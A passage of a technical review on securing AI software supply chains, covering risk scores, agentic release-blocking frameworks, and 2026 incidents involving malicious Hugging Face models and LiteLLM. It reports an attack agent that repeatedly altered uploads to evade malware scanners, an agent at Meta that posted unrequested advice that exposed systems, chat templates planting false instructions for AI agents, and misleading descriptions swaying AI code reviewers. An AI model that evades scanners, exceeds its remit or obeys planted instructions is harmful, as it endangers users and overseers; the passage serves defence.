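The objection applies more strongly to CORTEX. Its likelihoods come from ranks, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as many incidents as a 2, yet the formula multiplies them by impact. The curve that converts this product to *U* gives less weight to increases at the severe end. Raising the product from 5 to 10 adds 0.248 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. CORTEX answers the objection by claiming the opposite, that the curve gives extra weight to the most severe combinations.

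A total score can also hide its causes. KServe's fell by 7% while all 19 of its most feasible attacks remained just as feasible. AIRS avoids this problem by not giving a single score. The newer methods report details alongside the total: AgentRiskBOM lists what drives each score and which controls would help, Huang and colleagues trace each rating back to the files behind it, CORTEX shows its components, and CENTRY keeps a separate rating and limit for each source. Security teams should probably act on these details and use the total only to decide what to review first. Software that acts on the total alone could isolate a system without anyone knowing which part to fix.

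None of the four papers reports checking its scores against later incidents. CORTEX uses past incidents to set its likelihoods, which doesn't test whether it can predict new ones, and Huang and colleagues say they don't predict incident rates. EPSS forecasts are easier to test because anyone can count how many of the flaws attackers exploited within 30 days, whereas a score of 60 out of 100 or 0.682 isn't a forecast of how often something will happen in a set period. Researchers could still score a few hundred deployed systems, leave the scores unchanged for a year and see whether the systems rated riskiest had more incidents than those rated least risky.

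## Research frameworks that detect, score and block automatically

A risk score offers no protection until a person or program acts on it. Three recent proposals combine scoring with enforcement, so that a single system examines a component, scores its risk and can block it automatically.

*Resource-Optimized and Energy-Aware Agentic AI Framework Anchored on Blockchain* (Syed and Khan, 2026) presents AttestChain, whose AI agents inspect a release and record signed findings on a blockchain, where a fixed policy determines whether the release may proceed. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Defense in Software Supply Chain Security* (Syed, Belgaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system whose agents learn by trial and error which countermeasure to take. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes AGIL (Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer), which would evaluate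 every request and action of an AI service as it happens.

The first two protect a build pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that turns source code into a deployed service. AGIL would take over after deployment.

| Proposal | What exists | What it can block | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttestChain | A prototype, tested on 500 simulated builds | A whole release | Before deployment |
| 2025 agentic framework | A prototype, tested on simulated and real pipelines | A build, a dependency or a credential | During the build |
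| AGIL | A design on paper | A single request, answer or tool call | While the service runs |

### How AttestChain decides on a release

AttestChain has five agents, one each for the source code, the dependencies, the pipeline's settings, the finished files (such as container images) and the deployment settings. Each agent pairs a language model with ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners. The model chooses which tools to run, reads their results and writes a report with a risk score and a status of OK, WARN or FAIL.

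Suppose someone has slipped a line of code that steals passwords into a new version of the doctors' chatbot. The pipeline requests a check, and a coordinating program gives the task to the source agent. The agent fetches the code, identifies the changed files, runs its scanners on them and marks the build FAIL. A separate client program computes a hash of the report, signs the hash, status and build identifier together, and sends the result to the blockchain. When the pipeline later requests deployment of the build, the policy detects the FAIL and the pipeline stops.

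The blockchain is permissioned, meaning that a group of approved organisations runs it and no single member can rewrite it. Three small programs on it, called smart contracts, list the authorised agents, store their attestations and apply the release policy. The policy blocks a release in any of these cases:

- A required layer has no attestation.
- An attestation has an invalid signature or comes from an unauthorised agent.
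- Any layer has the status FAIL.
- The highest risk score in any layer is above a threshold.

Suppose the source is clean, but the dependency agent returns WARN with a risk of 0.6, while the other four return OK with scores below 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, the release goes ahead. It would still go ahead if all five agents returned WARN at 0.6, because only the highest score counts. Using the highest score avoids adding up grades with unequal steps, but it assumes that 0.6 means the same thing in every layer, and Syed and Khan report no calibration. Their simpler example policy requires an OK from every layer and would block this release. A team would have to choose between these rules before automating either.

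If an agent examines a layer twice, the worse status counts. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so without this rule a developer could repeat the check until it returned OK. The rule also means that repeating the check can't clear a mistaken FAIL.

### What the 500 builds measured

The test pipeline had a code repository with more than 200 commits, 48 outside libraries, 14 automated steps and an emulated deployment. Syed and Khan planted one to three flaws in each of 500 simulated builds, then compared AttestChain with manual review and conventional scanners.

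| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Flaws detected | 38% more than with conventional scanners |
| Time to verify a build | 39% less than with conventional scanners |
| Insecure releases blocked that scanners would have passed | 23 |
| Time for the blockchain to confirm a record | Hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds |

Every build contained a flaw, so the experiment can't show how often AttestChain blocks a harmless release. A policy that blocked everything would have caught every insecure build. The time saved is also hard to credit to the agents' intelligence. Syed and Khan attribute it to running the five agents in parallel, and ordinary scanners can run in parallel too.

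The 23 extra blocks came from missing evidence. That supports requiring a result from every check before anything ships, which a pipeline can enforce without a blockchain or a language model. It is unclear how much of a blockchain the test involved. Syed and Khan describe a permissioned ledger in one place but elsewhere allow for a simplified emulator or a record kept in one program's memory, which would have none of a blockchain's resistance to tampering.

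Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fairer design in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. They built a test of 89 malicious code changes and 50 harmless ones, fixed the correct answer for each before grading any tool, and named the commercial product used for comparison. Their own reviewer, PRGuard, wrongly blocked four or five of the 50 harmless changes, depending on which language model it used. Those 50 were real security fixes, so they were probably harder to clear than everyday changes. Even so, a false-block rate of 8% to 10% would be a serious nuisance in a busy pipeline, and AttestChain's rate could be higher or lower.

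### Learning which countermeasure to choose

AttestChain's policy is fixed, whereas the 2025 framework learns its policy by reinforcement learning. Its learning component tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. The framework uses language models to interpret the code, dependencies, permissions and logs, and the learning component picks the response.

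| Element | In the framework |
|---|---|
| State | The context of the current pipeline run |
| Actions | For example, block the build, quarantine a dependency or request a review |
| Episode | One complete run of the pipeline |
| Training | 50,000 simulated episodes, then further training on real pipelines |

The main terms of the reward are:

*Reward = α × (attack mitigated) − β × (false positive) − δ × (added build time)*

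Each of the first two brackets equals 1 if its event happened and 0 if it didn't. Syed and colleagues don't publish the weights, so the following example uses invented values of α = 10, β = 4 and δ = 1 per minute. It assumes a review takes one minute and is always correct.

| Chance that the dependency is malicious | Do nothing | Request a review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −3.3 |
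| 20% | 0 | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 0 | 8.0 | 8.6 |

A well-trained agent would ignore the dependency in the first row, ask for a review in the second and block it in the third. The weights set those boundaries. At a 60% chance, for example, the agent would request a review, but it would block if β were 2 instead of 4. An organisation that adopts such a system therefore chooses how many false blocks it will accept for each attack stopped, and it should be able to see the weights.

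In practice the agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn from its training runs. If attacks are far more common in the simulator than in the hospital's pipeline, it will learn to block too readily. Later training on real pipelines might not correct this, because those pipelines ran open-source projects chosen for their known vulnerabilities.

In the framework's most complete example, the code agent detects a pattern that suggests an injection attack, in which outside text is treated as a command. The agent that monitors the pipeline then checks how the code behaves when it runs. The learning component selects a countermeasure, the system carries it out through a standard connection to the pipeline, and a blockchain stores the observation, the action and the outcome.

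Syed and colleagues tested the prototype on GitHub Actions and Jenkins, two widely used pipeline systems. It added less than 6% to build time on average and carried out more than 90% of its countermeasures automatically. The rest could disrupt operations, so it left them for a person to confirm. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the automatic countermeasures were correct.

The baselines were rule-based checkers, provenance enforcement in the style of SLSA and in-toto, reinforcement learning without a language model, and an unnamed commercial scanner. Provenance enforcement verifies where a build came from, so it had little chance of finding an injection flaw in code from the legitimate source. Nobody can repeat the comparison with the commercial scanner without knowing the product. The paper shows accuracy and response times only in charts.

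The trials with one component removed are more informative. Without the language model, the framework found over 15% fewer of the flaws that depend on what code means. Without reinforcement learning, false positives and response times rose. Some outside evidence suggests that a team could do without reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a defender based purely on a language model, without retraining, matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent submitted to CAGE-2, a simulated cyber-defence benchmark. CAGE-2 doesn't test build pipelines, but the result suggests that a capable model with fixed rules around it should be the standard baseline.

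### Judging a service while it runs

A release check, like admission control, does nothing about copies that are already running. Even AttestChain's "runtime" agent only helped decide whether to deploy. The 2025 framework can revoke a credential, which might cut off a running service that depends on it, but its tests covered only pipelines.

AGIL is meant for this later stage. Suppose text hidden in a hospital document causes the chatbot to call a tool that would send a patient's record to an unfamiliar address. A gateway between the chatbot and the hospital's other systems would intercept the call and pass it to four classifiers working in parallel:

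- **Data sensitivity** looks for personal, medical and financial data and trade secrets.
- **Hallucination** compares the model's statements with trusted reference material.
- **Behavioural anomaly** compares the interaction with the system's usual pattern.
- **Agent action** compares the tool call with a written list of what the agent may do.

Depending on the resulting risk scores, the system would permit the action, modify it (for example by removing the patient's name), deny it, or pause it for a person to review. The gateway would deny this call, and the system would add a signed record of the whole decision to its log. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi want all this to take less than 100 milliseconds. They argue that people are too slow, citing an industry report of intruders moving from one machine to another in 27 seconds.

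The paper acknowledges having no prototype or performance data. Its 100-millisecond target comes from existing gateways, which mostly do simpler work than checking a medical statement against reference texts. The paper also gives no formula for combining the four scores. Depending on the formula, one mistaken classifier could block every answer, or a correct one could be outvoted.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi assess the design against three past incidents rather than by experiment. They estimate that it would have detected the LiteLLM supply chain attack of March 2026 in under five minutes, but this figure is theoretical. In another incident, an AI agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, which led to engineers gaining access to systems they weren't authorised to see. They estimate that AGIL would have stopped the post in under a second. That would require someone to have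 already written a rule against such posts, and an agent with permission to use the forum might well have been allowed to post.

AGIL could also run beside a service and only watch its traffic, which is easier to install but can't stop an action in time. For high-risk systems, its designers recommend putting the gateway directly in the traffic path. Even there, it would only block individual actions. Isolating a compromised service or rerouting its users would need other mechanisms.

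### A permanent record of a wrong judgement

All three proposals include a record that is hard to alter, but its value is easy to overestimate because the recorded findings can still be wrong. If AttestChain's dependency agent misses a malicious library, the blockchain permanently stores a validly signed approval of that library. The organisations that run the blockchain check who signed the finding but don't examine the library themselves.

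In two attacks in 2026, malicious software carried accurate provenance records. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries. They had got their own code into TanStack's legitimate pipeline and taken the temporary identity it used for signing (SLSA, 2026). The attestations were valid and named the correct repository and pipeline. On 1 June, according to the security research group Unit 42, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's account to publish at least 32 malicious packages, again with valid provenance.

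Copying those attestations to a blockchain would have preserved them but wouldn't have exposed the attack. AttestChain also assumes that attackers can't obtain signing keys, so its threat model doesn't cover the theft of a signing identity. According to SLSA, a build platform that isolated builds from each other and from the signing identity would have prevented the TanStack attack. The pipeline runs that published the malicious packages had failed, so a much simpler measure, an alert for packages published by failed runs, would have revealed the problem within minutes.

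The record is more useful afterwards, when investigators who learn that an agent made a mistake can look up every other release it approved. An insider also can't quietly delete the evidence. But AttestChain puts only a hash of each report on the blockchain and makes storing the full report optional. Without the report, investigators would find the approval but not the reasons for it. In the 2025 framework, removing the ledger had no effect on detection accuracy, and the paper describes the ledger as a governance tool.

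Whether this requires a blockchain depends on who has to trust the record. Several companies that share a pipeline might not want any one of them to control the log. A hospital with one contractor could probably use an ordinary signed log and keep a copy with an outside party. AGIL's log includes in each entry the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An operator with full control could still recompute the later hashes to hide the change, unless someone else holds a copy.

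A tool can also block a malicious change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard and CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial code review tool, on the same 31 malicious changes.

| | Changes blocked | Actual flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 |
| PRGuard with a DeepSeek model | 22 | 22 |

Both tools blocked nine of the 14 changes where the flaw was a missing safeguard, but PRGuard identified the flaw in all nine and CodeRabbit in only three. Another version of PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws, so the comparison may favour PRGuard. The gap still matters for automatic blocking because a developer who receives the wrong diagnosis will repair something else and resubmit the change, which may then pass with the original flaw intact.

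### How an attacker could mislead the agents

A language model that reviews code can be swayed by what an attacker writes about it. A scanner that only compares file hashes doesn't read that description. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed real security fixes to bring back the old flaws, then submitted the resulting code to eight AI reviewers with 15 kinds of misleading description.

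The same reviewer often rejected a change under one description and approved identical code under another. Reviewers did fairly well when they could check a description's claims against the code, but worse when it appealed to something they couldn't check. One mid-ranking model rejected the same code under other descriptions in over 80% of the cases where the description it handled worst had won approval.

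Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test, resisted misleading descriptions much better than the small ones, though some still swayed GPT-5.5. The failure rates overstate the everyday risk because Melo and colleagues kept only the roughly 1,000 changes that had fooled at least one of two small models. They recommend that a reviewer first list the claims in a description and then check each against the code or independent evidence. In AttestChain's experiment, flaws were planted in code and settings, but no text was designed to mislead its agents, so its detection figures don't cover this kind of attack.

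Adding an agent also gives attackers a new target. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 real pipelines that run AI agents and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws that could let an outsider's text reach an agent and influence what it or a later step did. An agent that can block builds or revoke credentials needs tight limits on its permissions, because an attacker who influences it could use those powers to disrupt the service.

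### A working defender, and some cheaper rules

The monitoring company Datadog already uses a language-model system, BewAIre, to examine code changes. On 27 February 2026, an AI agent attacked one of Datadog's public repositories. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, gives the times of the attack.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The attacker submits a malicious change |
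| 05:26:42 | The attacker's first command runs in the pipeline and fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 05:44:30 | The attacker submits a second change |
| 05:44:45 | A command from the second change runs |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the vulnerable pipeline |

Detection took 33 seconds, which is fast, but the first command had run 16 seconds earlier because the pipeline started work on the change before BewAIre had judged it. Ordinary restrictions contained the damage. The attacker could add a harmless branch but couldn't alter the main code or reach important secrets. The second attempt is the better argument for automatic action, since suspending the pipeline at the first alert would have stopped it.

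Datadog's BewAIre first screens each code change with a cheaper model and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can look up the author's history and inspect other files. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that the second stage raised accuracy on 690 test changes from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to none. The system also detected 95.5% of known malicious packages in Datadog's own collection. The company's researchers still check the packages it flags.

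Much simpler rules can block some of the same attacks. One is a cooldown, a waiting period during which a pipeline refuses any newly published version of a library. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's examination of ten supply chain attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks from reaching users. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists several package tools that added cooldowns in 2025 and 2026, including npm, the main tool for JavaScript packages.

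GitHub now offers controls on both installing and publishing packages. Its package firewall, which Zorz (2026) describes in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, blocks known malware and can block versions that are too recent. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces tokens that let a pipeline submit a new version but not publish it directly. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second proof of identity, so an attacker who stole only the token couldn't publish malware.

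Neither AttestChain nor the 2025 framework uses a waiting period as a baseline. A waiting period wouldn't catch the insecure code and outdated libraries in their tests, but comparing the agents with one would show how much protection they add against newly published malware. A waiting period also delays urgent patches, so the hospital would need an exception for versions that fix a flaw already in the KEV catalogue.

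## The malicious model files found on Hugging Face in November 2026

AttestChain and similar systems were tested mostly on flaws that their designers had planted. In November 2026, two security teams reported real malicious models on Hugging Face, several of which automatic scanners had not flagged. One team had searched the whole site, so its results also give a rough idea of how rare such files are. That rarity limits what a model hub can safely let a scanner do on its own.

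### The scan of 26 November

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face by the open-source security project malspark. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November. The "victims" in the title are downloads. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face doesn't count people, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

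All five models were in GGUF, the format for running models on personal machines. About 7% of the repositories (226,310) use it, and they hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, which would take nearly eight months to download over a one-gigabit connection. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scanner malspark fetched only the beginning and end of each file. The beginning records where the weights end, so software can tell whether anything was added after them. The scanner also examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples, leaving these five models.

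This method can cover a whole hub because malspark fetches only part of each file, but it misses programs hidden among the weights, which are in the part it doesn't fetch. Düzgün cites EvilModel, research from 2021 that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, and malspark itself hid data inside blocks of weights in the laboratory. The scan would also miss a backdoor trained into a model, because such a backdoor adds no surplus data and needs no change to the template. The scan covered only public repositories on one site on one day. The manual review depended on judging intent, so a malicious model presented as a research sample might have passed.

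*Canary*, a small project that checks GGUF templates, reports a higher count, with 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. Its developers graded their own findings and also counted templates that suppress content or otherwise change a model's answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Still, malspark's count of five is better read as a minimum.

### Why the files passed

Two accounts published the five models. Both attacks used the chat template, a small program, stored with the model, that turns the user's conversation into the text the model reads. A template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

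| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two different models | Three identical copies of one small model |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Malicious program inside the file | Yes | No |
| What the template did | Made the model begin every answer with a command | Gave AI agents a false system instruction when the user typed a common phrase |
| What the attack still needed | A user who ran the command | An agent with permission to run commands |
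| What it installed | A program that steals passwords, spies on the user and mines cryptocurrency | Unknown, because malspark couldn't recover the script |

Mir2k's program was stored after the end of the weights. Software that loads a GGUF file reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so it ignored the program and the model worked normally. Loading the file was harmless. The program started only if the user ran the command that the model printed, which extracted the program from the file. Safetensors, the format that AIRS accepts, prevents this because its loader rejects any file that contains unexplained data. Developers of GGUF software could add the same rule.

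The individual techniques were not new. The company Pillar Security had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Düzgün cites later laboratory tests on 18 models. But Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining a poisoned template with a program at the end of the file.

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, each time a publisher commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco supplies a customised version of the engine. The site also checks for executable code in pickle files and for leaked passwords, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. But antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live malspark files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

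The files probably escaped detection for several reasons. In one model, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removes the patterns that virus scanners recognise. In the other, Mir2k had put filler after the program, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. A template that adds ordinary sentences to a conversation contains no malware for a scanner to match. File size may also have mattered. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the site's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB at four bits each.

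### The update that activated the program

Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. On 26 November the account replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November got the malicious program, but not the instruction that would lead a user to start it.

A scanner that checked only templates would have correctly passed both models on 25 November, but that result would have been wrong a day later. A security team therefore has to treat a changed file as a new component and score it from scratch. The hospital could pin each model to one reviewed version and hash, then score any new version before a service loads it. If its servers always fetched the latest version, they would have received the activated template without anyone at the hospital approving it.

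A GGUF file contains the template, so replacing the template changes the file's hash. In other formats, the template is often in a separate file, so the team needs hashes of every file in the release.

Rescoring a file only after it changes isn't quite enough, though. The files from 22 and 24 November didn't change when malspark published its report on 27 November, but defenders then knew what was in them. A hospital that had pinned its version on 25 November would have avoided the activated template but kept the malicious program on its server. The hospital's score for that file should have changed when the report came out. To find the file, its team would have needed either the hash of every malicious version or a new scan of its stored files.

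Delayed activation can also get around the waiting periods that package tools now offer. A seven-day wait would have kept all five models away from a hospital, though only narrowly for timdedid's models, the first of which appeared on 21 November. But an attacker who knew of the rule could upload a clean model, wait eight days and then activate it. The wait therefore has to restart whenever the file changes.

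The age of a repository is an even worse guide. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected other companies to release, such as Qwen4-27B. Local Model Watch suggests they were preparation for later attacks. If so, a malicious file could eventually have appeared in a repository that was already months old.

### When Hugging Face disabled them

Accounts of the takedown differ mainly because their authors checked on different days.

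| Date | Event | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November | Mir2k activates its models, and malspark runs its scan | 1,502 |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings and reports all five models still online | 2,428 |
| 28 November | A news report describes all five as disabled | 2,807 |
| 29 November | Cornelißen confirms this through Hugging Face's programming interface | |

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had removed the models for breaching its content policy. The models were still online on 27 November, according to malspark, so Hugging Face removed them on 27 or 28 November, within about two days of the scan. Later articles that call the models "still online" repeat malspark's earlier status. Faisal's headline gives 2,428 downloads before the takedown, but the article gives the later total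 of 2,807. Some of those last downloads probably came from researchers who wanted samples.

The takedown didn't remove every copy. On 29 November Cornelißen found one of timdedid's models still available in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. It had been downloaded 173 times there, and its hash matched that of the malicious file in malspark's report. Hugging Face also can't remove the copies that remain on the machines of people who downloaded the models and in companies' internal model stores. A hospital that relied on the hub to withdraw bad models would still have to search its own servers.

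### The agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November, three days before malspark's report, the security company JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which describes a smaller, faster-moving campaign. The report attributes the campaign to a task run by ARTEX, an AI agent built for attacks. Nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

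The agent, which was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The files were a program for stealing passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded them. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine during a test and posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. JFrog got much of its evidence about who or what had made the model from that mistake.

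The first model carried its malicious code in several places, including two pickle files, which Hugging Face's scanners are designed to examine. ThreatRoundup implies that this version drew a warning but doesn't describe one. About five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained only code and settings, with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code would still run if a user allowed the model to execute its own Python files.

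After publishing the first model and before publishing the second, the agent had published nine malformed repositories to test how loading software would react. It had also set up two repositories for storing stolen data. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories, including the two models, the same day. JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

Five hours is a short time to find a version that the scanners don't flag. A human attacker could do the same, but an agent can keep uploading new versions with little effort and check each time whether a warning appears. Although this was a single, clumsy campaign, it suggests that a hub shouldn't treat the absence of a warning as approval, particularly for an account whose earlier upload was malicious.

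The stolen data also went to Hugging Face, into a repository the attacker controlled. A company that uses models from the hub usually has to allow connections to it, so a rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses wouldn't have stopped the theft. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described another attacker storing stolen data on the site in April. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the hub but not write to it, which works even if every scanner misses the model.

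### Finding a bad model and removing it

Earlier cases in 2026 show that detection and removal can fail separately. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, from March, describes a model that gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished, and the model was removed after someone reported it to Hugging Face.

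In May, Hugging Face's scanners flagged a model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it (Ali, 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report*). It stayed up because Hugging Face responds to unsafe files by warning visitors and advising the repository's owner to remove them. That advice is useful if the owner has made a mistake, but useless if the owner is the attacker.

The same month, a malicious copy of an OpenAI release became one of the most popular repositories on the site. It included a script that fetched password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it was downloaded more than 200,000 times before Hugging Face removed it. A delay of a few days can therefore matter a great deal when a malicious model becomes popular, which is the best argument for letting a scanner act without waiting for a person.

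### How often an alert would be right

The argument against it rests on how few files are malicious. The following illustrative calculation assumes a scanner that catches all five of malspark's models and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless GGUF repositories. The 0.1% rate is hypothetical, not measured from a real tool.

| | Repositories | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 226,305 | About 226 |
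| All | 226,310 | About 231 |

Only 5 of the 231 alerts, or about 2%, would be correct, even though the scanner correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless files. If Hugging Face deleted everything the scanner flagged, it would remove about 45 harmless repositories for every malicious one. Some would contain models that other companies' services load at startup, so deleting them could cause those services to fail. For nine out of ten deletions to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 400,000 harmless repositories.

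Quarantine makes the same alerts much more useful. The hub would block new downloads of a flagged file but keep the file until a person decided whether to release or delete it. At an assumed 15 minutes per alert, 231 reviews would take about 58 hours, and after that reviewers would need to check only new and changed files. A harmless publisher might lose a day of downloads, but a day was most of the time that Mir2k's attack was active. Downloads of the five models rose by 926 between the scan and the following day, and nearly all of the increase came from Mir2k's two models.

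Better evidence can also raise the share of correct alerts. If a second scanner also had a 0.1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the two would both wrongly flag only about 0.2 repositories, and nearly every joint alert would be right. In practice, a harmless file that triggers one scanner will often trigger another. Requiring both to agree would also let through malicious models that only one of them catches. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* acknowledges that the company's verdicts and Hugging Face's can differ in both directions.

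A hub could instead concentrate its checks on the models more likely to be malicious. All five repositories advertised models without the usual safety restrictions. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the site had such labels in July. If the scanner checked only 6,500 of these models and the five were among them, it would raise six or seven false alarms, and over 40% of its alerts would be correct. Attackers could respond by dropping the label, so it makes sense for a hub to review these models first, but it would still need to check the rest of the site.

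The real false alarm rate probably varies a lot with the kind of check. Software can detect data after a file's weights almost without error, although some harmless files may have such data too. Deciding whether a template's extra instructions are malicious takes judgement. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* similarly notes that code inside model files isn't always malicious, and says JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false positives for that reason. *Canary* reports no false positives among its 185,000 models. If that is right, its true false positive rate is probably below one in 60,000, and more than half of its alerts on malspark's collection would be correct, but nobody outside the project appears to have checked the result.

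The hospital can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than the hub can. If it runs 20 GGUF models and scans a new version of each every month, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would lead it to wrongly block a new version about once every four years. Any single alert would still most likely be false, but blocking a new version causes little disruption, because the service can keep running the version it already has while someone examines the new one. Blocking a model that is already answering doctors' questions is more disruptive, since the hospital then needs a clean replacement.

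## The LiteLLM compromises and how a service is isolated or rerouted

A service can switch to a clean model only if the software that does the switching is clean too. On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets applications call more than 100 language models. For a little over two and a half hours, companies that installed or updated LiteLLM could receive a program that stole their passwords and access keys. There had been a similar attack on LiteLLM in March.

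### From a forgotten key to a signed release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

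The attacker used it on 10 October to enter the agent system and found a token there for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all the owner's permissions. GitHub didn't require a second proof of identity, because it treats such tokens as already verified. The attacker then ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

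With three identities, the attacker could make changes that looked like ordinary proposals and approvals. Strict approval rules blocked an attempt to redirect the release pipeline this way, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off. The pipeline then fetched its code from a malicious repository.

Until that week, a release had also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. To publish fixes faster, the team had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway.

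*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) gives separate times for each place that distributed the release: PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and Docker Hub and GitHub's registry, which distribute container images.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:47 | Malicious images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's team learns of the release |
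| 13:23 | The PyPI download ends |
| 13:51 | The images disappear from GitHub's registry |
| 14:20 | The images disappear from Docker Hub |

The package was on PyPI for about 103 minutes, and the LiteLLM team didn't know for nearly 80 of them. According to Park, the security company Upwind reported it first. A faster reaction after that could have shortened the exposure by less than half an hour on PyPI but by well over an hour on Docker Hub, where the team first had to wake the people with access. An automatic way to freeze its own registries would have helped the team there.

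Markovic (2026), in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, lists four Docker tags that pointed to the malicious images, including "latest" and "main-stable". An operator who asked for the stable version therefore got the malicious one. (Markovic's article also repeats LiteLLM's first theory of how the attacker got the tokens, which Jensen and Wang's account replaced a day later.)

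The malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. If it could reach the gateway's database, it also copied every model supplier's key stored there. It encrypted all this and sent it to litellm.dev, a domain registered on 13 October that resembles LiteLLM's real one, litellm.ai. On Linux and macOS it also installed a backdoor.

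The official source of version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so reading it wouldn't have revealed any of this. LiteLLM's pipeline had built the release from the attacker's repository and signed it.

The security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, but Park points out that such counts include automatic copies, so nobody knows how many machines ran the malware. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

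### What LiteLLM fixed after March

The March attack, which Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi used to assess their AGIL design, began with Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline ran without pinning it to a specific version. According to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, attackers had replaced Trivy with a malicious copy, which stole the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause. With the token, the attackers could upload packages themselves without using LiteLLM's pipeline.

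| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
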